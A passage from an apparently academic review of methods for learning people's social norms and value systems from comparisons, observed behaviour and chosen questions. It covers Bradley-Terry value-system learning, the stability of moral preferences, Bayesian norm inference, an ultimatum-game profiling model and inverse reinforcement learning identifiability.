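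Newer results are mixed. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people agreed almost perfectly when they compared image captions and less well when they rated them. Yet a program that learned from ratings predicted caption quality slightly better than one that learned from comparisons, and it was unclear how much time comparing saved, because people had to read two captions for each choice. Some of the human tests are also very small, such as the one in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which recruited seven people and kept five.

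*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that comparison had an advantage of 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points in predicting people's emotional ratings, but AI models made the comparisons. None of these experiments asked people about a social norm. The case for comparing norms therefore relies on evidence from other kinds of judgement, and the measured advantage was small for the kinds most similar to judgements about norms.

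### Learning value systems from comparisons

Computer scientists have used the Bradley-Terry model to learn what they call a value system, meaning the weights that a person gives to ideals such as safety or comfort. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of comparison. The first is about which of two options better serves one ideal, such as which train journey is more comfortable. The researchers assume that people in a society largely agree on these judgments. The second is about which option a person prefers overall, which depends on her own weights.

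A neural network learns a score for every option on every ideal from the first kind of answer. It learns the weights, which add up to 1, from the second kind. An option's overall score is the weighted sum of its scores on the ideals.

The weights depend on the spacing of those scores as well as their order. In an example from the paper's supplement, a traveller compares three routes. The fast, expensive route scores 1 for speed and 0 for cheapness, the slow, cheap route scores 0 for speed and 1 for cheapness, and the third lies between them on both. She likes the fast route best and the middle one least. If the middle route scores 0.3 on both ideals, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for cheapness reproduce her order, with totals of 0.6 for the fast route, 0.4 for the slow one and 0.3 for the middle one.

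Now suppose the middling route scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for cheapness. No weights can reproduce her order, because ranking the fast route above the cheap one requires more weight on speed than on cheapness, and ranking the cheap route above the middling one requires the reverse. Yet both sets of scores fit everything people said about which route is faster and which is cheaper.

The researchers' program therefore learns the scores and weights together. This rules out score spacings that don't work with any weights, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. With the first set of scores, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would fit the traveller's order just as well.

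The researchers tested the method on real choices by 388 Swiss travellers, who had each chosen between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Nobody had asked the travellers which route better served each ideal, so the researchers used rules to generate the answers. The faster route counted as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a route with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. The program matched these rules perfectly, but that is little evidence of whether travellers share one idea of comfort.

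A single set of weights reproduced 80.7% of the travellers' choices, with nearly all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect this was because the comfort rule gave no answer in 28% of the pairs, so the program could score those pairs in whatever way best fitted the choices. Three sets of weights, for three groups of travellers, raised the figure to 84.5%. A model that predicted choices without using the ideals reached about 96%. These figures appear to measure fit to the choices the programs learned from, which favours the more flexible model. Even so, the researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences were too complex for a weighted sum of three simple ideals.

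A sequel, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to decisions that unfold over time. Each comparison is between two whole sequences of actions, and the program also learns how to act on each group's weights. All the data came from simulated agents. In one simulation, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 drivers balanced reaching their destination against comfort and the safety of pedestrians.

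Each agent compared 200 pairs of sequences by overall preference and 200 by each ideal, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. While learning, the program also asked agents about new sequences. It correctly predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences in the test set and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 91.5% and 77.1% for the 2025 method. It was less accurate about what comfort meant to the drivers, at 74.8%.

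The researchers had built these agents to follow weighted sums of shared scores, which is the structure the program is designed to find. The test therefore shows that the program can recover such weights when they exist, but the Swiss data give some reason to doubt that people's preferences are so simple. Neither paper tries to find the point at which conduct becomes forbidden, so a learned value system can rank one firefighter's conduct above another's when both might be forbidden.

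### When the answers change

A researcher who asks each question only once has to assume that people would give the same answer later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

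When one patient was the obvious choice, people gave their usual answer, meaning the one they chose more often, about 99% of the time. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. This figure can't fall below 50%, even for someone who answers by tossing a coin. All but five of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair. They also changed their answers more often when the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to their own choices, gave the two patients similar scores.

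Boerstler and colleagues consider the reply that a person who finds two patients almost equally deserving may choose differently on different days while applying the same principles. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this variation. Under it, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 1.8 should choose the higher-scoring one about 86% of the time. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients. The least stable answers are also the ones researchers most need, because close cases are the most useful for locating the boundary between two choices.

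Researchers could also pool many people's answers so that changes of mind average out, but pooling can make disagreement look like indecision. Answers to one of the controversial pairs split 53% to 47%, so a pooled model would give the two patients nearly equal scores, as if everyone found the choice difficult. Yet individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time, so most had a view and largely kept to it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) makes a similar objection to earlier work that reduced everyone's comparisons to one set of scores.

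Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person probably comes from the fitting, since models fitted in the same way to answers generated by a fixed rule still agreed on only about 88% of pairs. The 80% and 74% figures are also not directly comparable, because the models compared across people were each fitted to all of a person's sessions and so used more data.

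*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to separate sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random slips alone would not produce that pattern, so some people's principles, or at least their ways of deciding, had probably changed. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. The error rate in predicting answers was 5% to 16% higher for the participants who were least stable on both measures than for the stable ones.

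The 404 participants were only a third of those who had passed the attention checks, and the people who dropped out may have given less stable answers. The experiment also doesn't show that comparison is less reliable than rating, since nobody rated the patients.

Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person's answers change. If she has thought harder about the patients, the later answer seems better, but if she is tired, it may be worse. Researchers can't tell which has happened from her choices alone, but they could also ask for her reasons, as the interviewers did in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), where each participant talked through three difficult kidney cases.

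Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough when the answers are likely to be clear or the stakes are low. For difficult and important questions, they recommend asking the same people again later. In the queue example, the question most worth repeating is whether 80 cm is acceptable. If 62 of 100 people said yes one week and 55 the next, the estimated limit would move from about 70 cm to 76 cm, even if their answers to every comparison stayed the same.

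## Inferring the norm from behaviour

People's behaviour shows a great deal about their norms without anyone having to ask. A camera above a supermarket queue can record thousands of distances between shoppers in a day without taking up their time or making them think in centimetres. Behaviour also takes more effort than talk. A survey respondent can call it very appropriate to return a cafeteria tray and never return one, but a diner who returns hers has to carry it across the room. Observation also avoids the risk that a list of answers will sway the result.

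Travellers often infer norms from behaviour. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) give the example of a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country, with a tray-return point at the far end and no signs. One diner returns her tray. Another leaves hers on the table, and a third person tells her off. Most visitors would conclude that the locals expect diners to return their trays, even though only one of the two did.

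However, the first diner may simply like a tidy room. Tan and Ong propose that people handle this by treating a norm as shared by everyone in the place and a desire as belonging to one person. Both diners' behaviour is then evidence about the norm, but the second diner's behaviour is not evidence about the first diner's desires.

### Working out whether a norm exists

Bayes' rule puts this reasoning into numbers. An observer starts with some odds that the norm exists and multiplies them by how many times more likely each observation is if the norm exists than if it doesn't. The percentages below are invented for illustration, and the starting odds are even.

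| Observation | Chance if the norm exists | Chance if it doesn't | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diner returns her tray | 80% | 40% | 2 to 1 |
| Another leaves hers | 20% | 60% | 2 to 3 |
| A bystander tells her off | 30% | 3% | 20 to 3 |

The final odds amount to a probability of about 87%. The telling-off changes the odds most, because strangers rarely scold each other over a matter of taste.

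Tan and Ong's model adds the desires of the person who acts and of the person who might object. They compared three versions. In the fully connected version, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. In the joint-effect version, the norm affects actions without changing desires. In the desire-mediation version, the norm affects actions only by changing desires.

Tan and Ong tested the versions of the calculation on 200 Americans, who read two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray in a restaurant while Casey watches unnoticed, and Casey can speak up or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy. Some participants supplied the inputs to the calculation, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely Bailey was to return the tray if there was a norm but she didn't want to. About 50 others per story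 made the inferences themselves, for example how likely the norm was after Casey spoke up. Tan and Ong then checked how closely the calculated answers correlated with these people's average answers.

| Version | Tray story | Littering story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only, no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
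| Norm only, no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants lowered their estimate of the norm when someone broke it and raised it again when a bystander objected, as the calculation predicts. Tan and Ong favour the fully connected version, partly because participants said a norm would change both what people want and what they do even when they don't want to. The littering results support this choice, but in the tray results the two rival versions did slightly better, and desires alone did just as well. Tan and Ong suspect that participants differed too much in how they think about norms for the averages to settle the matter. Many participants were also sure, before they saw anyone act, that the norm existed.

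The experiment shows that a program can imitate the conclusions people draw, but not that those conclusions are right. The program also needed people to state how likely each action was, so its input did not come from behaviour alone.

Tan and Ong infer whether a norm exists, but the same calculation could infer a norm's value if each hypothesis were a possible value. Suppose an observer thinks the closest acceptable distance in a queue is equally likely to be 60 cm or 100 cm. Someone stops at 70 cm and the person in front glares. If a glare has a 5% chance under the 60 cm norm and a 40% chance under the 100 cm norm, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of 100 cm. The main difficulty is knowing how likely a glare is under each norm.

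### A model of claims in the ultimatum game

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to recover more detail about each person, though all their people were simulated. A program they call the profiling agent observes a simulated proposer's claims and estimates how highly she ranks wealth over fairness, and how much weight she gives these moral values compared with the norm. Her claim (the paper's word is "demand") follows the weighted average from the start of this reference:

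claim = w × (preferred claim) + (1 − w) × (norm value)

A proposer never sees what other proposers claim, so she has to work out the norm from the responders' replies. *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2019) gives a rule for doing this. A rejection suggests that she claimed more than people expect, and an acceptance suggests that she did not. The norm value is the midpoint between the lowest claim she has seen rejected and the highest she has seen accepted. If those are 650 and 550, the norm value is 600.

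Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added rules for proposers who haven't yet seen both kinds of reply:

| Replies so far | Norm value |
|---|---|
| None | A random draw with mean 561.8 and standard deviation 128.9, matching human first-round claims |
| Only rejections | Midpoint between the lowest rejected claim and 500 |
| Only acceptances | Midpoint between the highest accepted claim and 1000 |

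These rules are lopsided. If a proposer opens with 560 and the responder refuses, her norm value becomes 530, but if the responder accepts, it becomes 780.

Responders use the same weighted average to set the highest claim they will accept, but their norm value is the average of the claims they have seen. Their replies therefore partly reflect their own moral values, which the proposer then treats as information about the norm. A greedy proposer who only wanted to avoid rejection would have good reason to track the same two numbers, so the proposer's norm value in the model might instead be her estimate of the highest claim responders will accept.

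### The preferred claim, and a probable misprint

A proposer's moral values enter the model through one number, di, the importance she gives to wealth minus the importance she gives to fairness. Her preferred claim is the one with the highest utility. If x is the share she claims, and f measures how fair the claim is, then

utility = −(1 + 0.5di) / (x + 0.5) − (1 − 0.5di) / (f + 0.5)

In Mercuur and colleagues' version, f = 1 − |0.5 − x| / 0.5, which equals 1 for an equal split and 0 for a claim to the whole sum, as a measure of fairness should. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues omit the "1 −", including in the published version, so their f is 0 for an equal split and 1 for a claim to the whole sum. As printed, both parts of the formula are highest when x = 1, so every proposer whose di lies between −2 and 2 would prefer to claim all 1000, however much she cared about fairness.

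The mistake is probably only in the text. With the "1 −" restored, the preferred claim behaves sensibly:

| di | Preferred claim |
|---|---|
| −0.12 or less | 500 |
| 0 | 525 |
| 0.5 | 631 |
| 1 | 743 |
| 1.5 | 881 |
| 1.79 or more | 1000 |

Changes in di affect the claim only when di is between −0.12 and 1.79. In steps of 0.01, that range contains 192 values. The program also tries 101 weights from 0 to 1, which gives 192 × 101 = 19,392 combinations, the number that the paper reports. The printed range starts at −0.15, which would give 19,695. The simulations therefore seem to have used the correct formula.

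### Fitting the model to human data

To make the simulated players resemble people, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that best matched Cooper and Dutcher's human data. They compared average claims, acceptance rates and the spread of both in rounds 1 and 10.

| | Humans | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Average claim, round 1 | 561.8 | 557.9 |
| Average claim, round 10 | 584.2 | 646.8 |
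| Acceptance rate, round 1 | 81% | 88% |
| Acceptance rate, round 10 | 87% | 92% |

They describe the match as fairly close. Simulated and human claims are close in round 1, but by round 10 the simulated claims have risen by 89 and the human claims by only 22. The rule for proposers who have seen only acceptances is a likely cause of this difference, since it pulls their norm value towards 1000.

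The paper's fitted settings give di a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the value weight w a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The mean for w is also puzzling, because a weight has to lie between 0 and 1, and a negative one would mean that a proposer moves away from her own preferred claim. The paper doesn't explain this figure, and it can't have come from the search the paper describes, which covered only mean weights from 0 to 1.

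The most likely explanation is that the labels were swapped. Mercuur and colleagues had found a best fit for di with a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14, almost the same as the strange pair. The simulated results also fit a swap. The paper reports a standard deviation of 109.2 for preferred claims. With a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14 for di, the restored formula gives about 111, whereas the printed settings give about 54. With a mean weight of 0.5, the swapped settings also imply an average opening claim of about 559, close to the reported 557.9. Nobody has confirmed the swap in print, so anyone reusing the model should refit it.

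Even a good match to averages would be only limited evidence that individuals decide this way. In Mercuur and colleagues' simulations, players who followed only their moral values also reproduced human first-round claims and acceptance rates. Players who followed only norms matched human claims over ten rounds but accepted claims less often than humans did. No mixture of the two kinds of player matched the human data on every measure.

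### What the program recovered by watching

Suppose a proposer's norm value is 600 and she claims 660. At least three descriptions fit:

0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 600 = 660
0.5 × 720 + 0.5 × 600 = 660
0.3 × 800 + 0.7 × 600 = 660

Any weight w from 0.15 to 1 produces 660 if the preferred claim is 600 + 60/w. By a rough count, 70 of the program's 19,392 combinations produce 660 once the claim is rounded to a whole number.

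The responder's reply determines whether the next round helps the observer tell the three descriptions apart. Suppose her norm value of 600 came from an accepted claim of 550 and a rejected one of 650. If the responder accepts 660, that becomes the highest accepted claim, and her norm value rises to 655. Her next claim would then be about 682, 688 or 699, depending on which description is correct. If the responder rejects 660, the highest accepted claim is still 550 and the lowest rejected claim is still 650. Her norm value therefore stays at 600, she claims 660 again, and the observer still can't tell which description is correct.

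Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ran the 20-round game 100 times. Their program had advantages that no observer of real people would have. It contained the exact formula the simulated proposers used to make their claims, and it had a record of every reply they received, so it could calculate the norm value in each round. The simulated proposers always followed the formula. Only di and w were unknown, so the program tried every combination of the two and kept the one whose predicted claims were closest to the observed claims.

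With one to four rounds of data, an average of 69.2 combinations fitted equally well. The share of cases with a single best combination rose steeply up to the fourth round, reached 57.4% with ten rounds, and levelled off at about 60%. More rounds probably stopped helping because a reply changes the norm value only when it is the lowest rejection or the highest acceptance so far, and a proposer whose norm value has settled keeps making the same proposal.

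Accurate predictions do not show that the program has found the right description. With ten rounds, its typical error in reproducing a claim was 0.082 on a scale of 1000, yet more than 40% of cases were still ambiguous.

It is less clear how much this ambiguity matters. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that ignoring it could lead to great regret. But after ten rounds the standard deviation of the estimates was just 0.021 for di and 0.008 for the weight. These figures appear to describe the combinations left over for each proposer. If so, those combinations were mostly close together, with weights such as 0.60 and 0.61. An average could still hide a few proposers with a weight of 0, for whom every preferred claim fits.

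A unique answer may also be wrong. The paper measures accuracy by predicted claims and doesn't report how close the estimated weights came to the true ones. If the labels were indeed swapped, about two-thirds of the simulated people had a di below −0.12 and all of them preferred exactly 500, so the program couldn't have distinguished those who leaned slightly towards fairness from those devoted to it.

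A program can do better by asking the proposer questions instead of waiting for an informative reply, but one kind of ambiguity remains however much behaviour it observes.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal what people want

Suppose the program correctly finds that a proposer has a weight of 0.6 and a preferred claim of 700. Now imagine another proposer who wants an equal split but has a habit of overclaiming by 200 whenever she follows her own judgement:

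claim = 0.6 × (500 + 200) + 0.4 × (norm value)

Suppose two people make the same claim at every norm value. One wants 700 and acts accordingly, while the other wants 500 and keeps making a mistake. An assistant bargaining for them should treat them differently, but it couldn't tell them apart by watching what they claim.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely.

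Several absurd accounts therefore fit any proposer's behaviour perfectly. She might want nothing and act mechanically. She might want to perform exactly the actions she performs, for their own sake. Or she might want the opposite of what she appears to want and reliably choose what she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out such accounts. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd ones contain almost nothing else. A sensible account also has to separate a person's wants from her biases, which makes it longer. The account with the opposite wants is about as simple as the sensible one, since reversing both a program's goals and how it chooses takes only a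 few extra instructions.

This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, admit that nobody has settled what that means, and call their results semi-formal.

A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. Everitt and colleagues studied machines whose information on rewards may be corrupt, and their result has been applied to this problem. Whatever such a machine does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

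Yet people judge one another's wants every day, and often agree on who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that humans share what they call normative assumptions, or assumptions about people's wants or planning that can't be deduced from behaviour. They conclude that engineers have to build such assumptions in. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that their formula for claims serves as one, and Tan and Ong's premise that norms are shared while desires are personal serves a similar purpose.

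Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that proposers want money, rather than wanting to be poor and choosing badly. Others are open to reasonable dispute, such as whether a proposer who claims 600 instead of 900 respects a norm or fears rejection. The theorem is most troubling for disputes like this, because an engineer can't settle them by collecting more claims, and they affect whether there is a norm to enforce at all.

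### What an assumed planner leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from behaviour. Most work on it starts by assuming a planner, which is a model of how people choose actions given their reward function. A common assumption is that people take better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the absurd accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but more than one reward function can still fit the behaviour.

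*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why. Under such a planner, choices depend only on differences in value between the available actions, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a situation doesn't change the choice. As with comparisons of cases, someone who watches shoppers choose 80 cm over 40 cm can't tell whether the shoppers consider 40 cm forbidden or merely second best. Researchers can add a convention that picks out one reward function, but this doesn't show that the shoppers have that reward function.

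When actions have later consequences, rewards can also move from one step to another without changing behaviour. Suppose one diner gets 10 points of satisfaction from returning her tray. Another gets 10 points from picking hers up and loses 10 if she puts it down anywhere but the return point. Both carry their trays across the room to the return point. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result, credited to work from 2002 and 2021, that behaviour determines rewards only up to shifts of this kind, however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous quantities such as distance, and adds that the reward for anything that never happens can take any value. This is a problem for well-kept norms, because if nobody ever jumps a queue, behaviour can't show how bad jumping it would be.

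Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when this ambiguity does harm. They find that, for the standard planners, it is harmless if the learned reward function is used only in the environment where it was learned, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one. For example, if a waiter began taking every tray as soon as a diner lifted it, the diner who enjoys returning trays would no longer have a reason to get up, but the one who enjoys picking them up still would. Similarly, the three descriptions of the proposer who claims 660 give the same prediction when the norm value is 600, but predict claims of 620, 610 and 590 in a group where it is 500.

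Skalse and Abate worry more about planners that are slightly wrong, and show that even a small error about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. The ultimatum-game model has a similar problem. Suppose a proposer puts a weight of 0.6 on her preferred claim of 700. When the norm value rises from 600 to 620, her claim rises from 660 to 668. If the observer's rule for reading replies puts the new norm value at 655 instead, he will estimate her weight at 0.85 and conclude that she barely responds to norms. Real players might well use a different rule from the one in the model, for example by forgetting early rounds.

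More realistic planners reduce such errors, and researchers have built planners that include human tendencies such as impatience and risk aversion. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever produce an error-free planner, so it matters which planner errors still allow a sound inference.

Researchers have also looked for ways to narrow the set of rewards when the assumed planner is right. One is to watch people in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the consequences of actions differ enough between environments, the learned rewards will carry over to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains. Another is to assume that rewards have a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes, for example, that rewards that vary over time change only occasionally. Armstrong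 and Mindermann's objection to simplicity applies when both the planner and the reward are unknown, so it doesn't conflict with this approach.

A more modest aim is to recover only what a particular use requires. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which one player responds to another. It shows that a single fixed pair of strategies can be too little to identify the exact reward, so it looks for one that leads to roughly the same responses as the true reward. That could be enough for a program that bargains with people and must predict their replies. But a program that must decide whether a claim of 660 breaks a norm needs the norm value, and two accounts that predict the same replies may give different values.

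## Probing people with chosen questions

Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest claim that a responder will accept. If proposers keep claiming about 550, she can watch him for a hundred rounds without learning whether he would accept 650. If she makes the claims herself, she can start with 500, go up to 750 when he accepts, and come down to 625 when he refuses. Each reply halves the range of possible limits, so ten replies are enough to find his limit to the nearest whole number between 0 and 1000.

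A questioner can create an informative situation instead of waiting for one, as an observer must. Waiting worked poorly in the simulated ultimatum games, where the share of proposers with a single best description levelled off at about 60%, however long the program observed them.

Well-chosen questions get more information from each answer, so a wrong answer also does more damage. In the example, if the responder refuses 500 because he is in a bad mood, every later question will be about amounts below 500, and none of the nine remaining answers can correct the mistake.

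### Asking for the next claim

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues gave their profiling agent two ways to question a simulated proposer. In both, the agent plays the responder in a side game, so its replies don't affect how the proposer plays the main game. The agent asks questions only when several combinations of di (how much more the proposer values wealth than fairness) and the value weight w fit the proposer's past claims equally well.

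The first way, search-based probing, repeats one question: what would you claim next?

1. The program asks for the claim and records it together with the proposer's current norm value.
2. It tries all the combinations of di and w again, and stops if only one fits best.
3. Otherwise it replies. It rejects the claim if it is lower than every claim she has seen rejected so far, or if she has seen no rejections. Failing that, it accepts the claim if it is higher than every claim she has seen accepted, or if she has seen no acceptances.
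4. The reply changes her norm value, and the program asks again, up to a set number of questions.

The paper gives no worked example, so these numbers only illustrate its rules. A proposer has seen a responder accept 500 and another reject 700, so her norm value is the midpoint, 600. She claims 660. As before, this could mean a weight of 0.6 and a preferred claim of 700, or 0.5 and 720, or 0.3 and 800. Because 660 is lower than 700, the program rejects it. This makes 660 the lowest rejected claim and moves her norm value only from 600 to 580. Her next claim will be 652, 650 or 646, depending on which pair is correct.

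Those three are far enough apart for a program to separate them, at least when the proposer follows her formula exactly. Closer descriptions take longer to separate. The table compares the first proposer with someone who has a weight of 0.61 and a preferred claim of 698.

| Question | Norm value | Claim (0.60, 700) | Claim (0.61, 698) | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 660 | 660 | Reject |
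| 2 | 580 | 652 | 652 | Reject |
| 3 | 576 | 650 | 650 | Reject |
| 4 | 575 | 650 | 650 | Accept |
| 5 | 650 | 680 | 679 | |

The norm value barely changes until the fourth reply. A claim between the highest accepted claim and the lowest rejected one could get either reply, but the program checks for rejection first, so it keeps rejecting until the proposer repeats herself.

This order seems to be a weakness of the design. A claim above the norm value is closer to the lowest rejection than to the highest acceptance, so rejecting it moves the norm value less than accepting it would. If the program had accepted 660, the norm value would have risen to 680, and the two proposers would have answered the second question differently (692 and 691).

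### Asking what would have happened otherwise

In counterfactual probing, the proposer says what she would claim next if a responder had accepted a claim he rejected, or rejected one he accepted. The program chooses which round she is asked about.

1. For each past round, it works out what her norm value would be if that one reply had gone the other way. It considers an accepted claim only if it is lower than every rejected one, and a rejected claim only if it is higher than every accepted one.
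2. It measures how far each of these imagined norm values is from the nearest one already in its data, and picks the round with the greatest distance.
3. It asks about that round, records the answer and tries all the combinations again.
4. It stops when only one combination fits best, or when it has asked as many questions as there were rounds to observe.

The proposer in the example has two past replies to reconsider. If one responder had rejected 500, she would have seen only rejections, and her norm value would be 500 under the rule for that case. If the other had accepted 700, she would have seen only acceptances, and her norm value would be 850, the midpoint between 700 and 1000. Since 850 is further from 600 than 500 is, the program asks what she would claim if the other responder had accepted 700.

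The three original descriptions now predict claims of 760, 785 and 835, instead of the 652, 650 and 646 that followed the first search reply. The proposer with a weight of 0.61 would claim 757, so a single question also separates her from the proposer with a weight of 0.60.

If two descriptions predict the same claim at one norm value, their predictions at another differ by

difference in claims = difference in weights × change in norm value

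If two weights differ by 0.01, the claims they produce differ by 0.2 when the norm value falls by 20 and by 2.5 when it rises by 250. The simulated proposers round their claims to whole numbers, which usually removes a difference of 0.2 but never one of 2.5, so counterfactual probing needs fewer questions.

The change can be smaller. If the proposer had also seen a rejection at 720, imagining that 700 had succeeded would raise her norm value only to 710. The paper's printed steps also don't show the program deleting the original reply. If the program kept the real rejection of 700 alongside the imagined acceptance, the norm value would be 700 instead of 850. That is still a change of 100, five times the change after the first search reply.

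### Results with simulated proposers

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested both methods on the simulated proposers from their 100 games. These are the results when the program had first observed ten rounds:

| Method | Cases with a single best combination | Average number of questions | Standard deviation of norm values in the data | Standard deviation of estimated di |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 57.4% | none | 36.1 | 0.021 |
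| Search-based probing | 86.7% | 8.2 | 42.6 | 0.011 |
| Counterfactual probing | 83.5% | 1.8 | 45.5 | 0.013 |

Both methods removed most of the ambiguity. Search removed only 3.2 percentage points more than counterfactual probing, and it took 6.4 more questions to do so. The norm values in the data varied most after counterfactual probing, even though it asked far fewer questions, which fits the explanation above. The typical error in predicting claims rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.095 with search and 0.098 with counterfactuals, which hardly matters on a scale of 1000.

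According to the paper's text, the program resolved 33.2% of ambiguous cases with search and 27.2% with counterfactuals, but the table implies much higher shares. After ten rounds of watching, 42.6% of cases were ambiguous. Search resolved 29.3 of those 42.6 percentage points, or about 69%, and counterfactuals resolved 26.1, or about 61%.

The two figures make more sense as percentage-point increases in the share of all cases, probably averaged over different numbers of observed rounds. The paper also reports gains per question of 4.1% for search and 16.5% for counterfactuals. Dividing 33.2 by 4.1 gives about 8 questions, and dividing 27.2 by 16.5 gives about 1.6, both close to the figures in the table. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues kept the same wording in the final published version, so the table is the better source for anyone quoting the study.

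These results don't show how many questions a human would need. The simulated proposers never forget a round or misunderstand a question, so they answer hard questions as easily as simple ones. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals could be very demanding for a person, who would have to recall a particular round and what seemed normal at the time, then imagine the round turning out differently. With search, the person only has to make another claim, based on what they have just seen. The researchers therefore recommend search when the number of questions doesn't matter, and counterfactuals when it has to be small.

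Even someone with a perfect memory might not reason as the formula assumes. If a proposer imagines that 700 had succeeded and concludes that 700 is normal, not 850, the program will overestimate her weight, as did the observer who used the wrong rule for reading replies. The program might well find a single best combination that is wrong. People may also answer questions about imagined rounds differently from how they would act in real ones.

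### Choosing the most informative question

Both methods choose questions by a rule of thumb, which is to spread out the norm values. Active learning is the general name for letting a program choose the data it learns from, and it offers a more principled rule. The program can estimate how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty, and ask the best one. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use a standard measure of this, the expected information gain:

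information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the truth were known

They illustrate it with a game of guessing a famous person, measuring uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Whether the person is European has an uncertainty of 0.97 bits, since about half the candidates are. Once the questioner knows who the person is, only 0.17 bits remain, so the gain is 0.80. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But few people know this about Barack Obama, for example, so 0.88 bits remain even when the questioner knows the name, and the gain is only 0.01.

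The second half of the formula matters for norms too. A program that only asked questions whose answers it could least predict might ask shoppers whether a robot should stop 80 cm or 81 cm away. Their answers would be nearly random, even if the program had an exact model of their views on personal space. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by modeling answers as unreliable when two items are nearly identical or too dissimilar to compare. Its program then constructs the most informative pair instead of scoring every pair on a long list. The paper tests this method on synthetic preferences, text summaries and the tuning of a simulated mobile robot.

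A program's questions can also be too narrow. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that if every question involves the current best guess, the program may settle on an answer that beats similar answers but not more distant ones. If people tolerate a robot either well back from the queue or right beside the counter, a program that only adjusts its first guess by a few centimetres would find one of these positions and miss the other.

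How much active learning helps depends on whether the program's assumptions about people's behavior are correct. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated people who compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need a kidney. One program asked about the pair for which its current model predicted the answer with the least confidence, another asked about the pair with the highest expected information gain, and a third picked pairs at random. Each simulated person answered between 5 and 50 questions, and the researchers then checked how well each program predicted 1,000 further choices.

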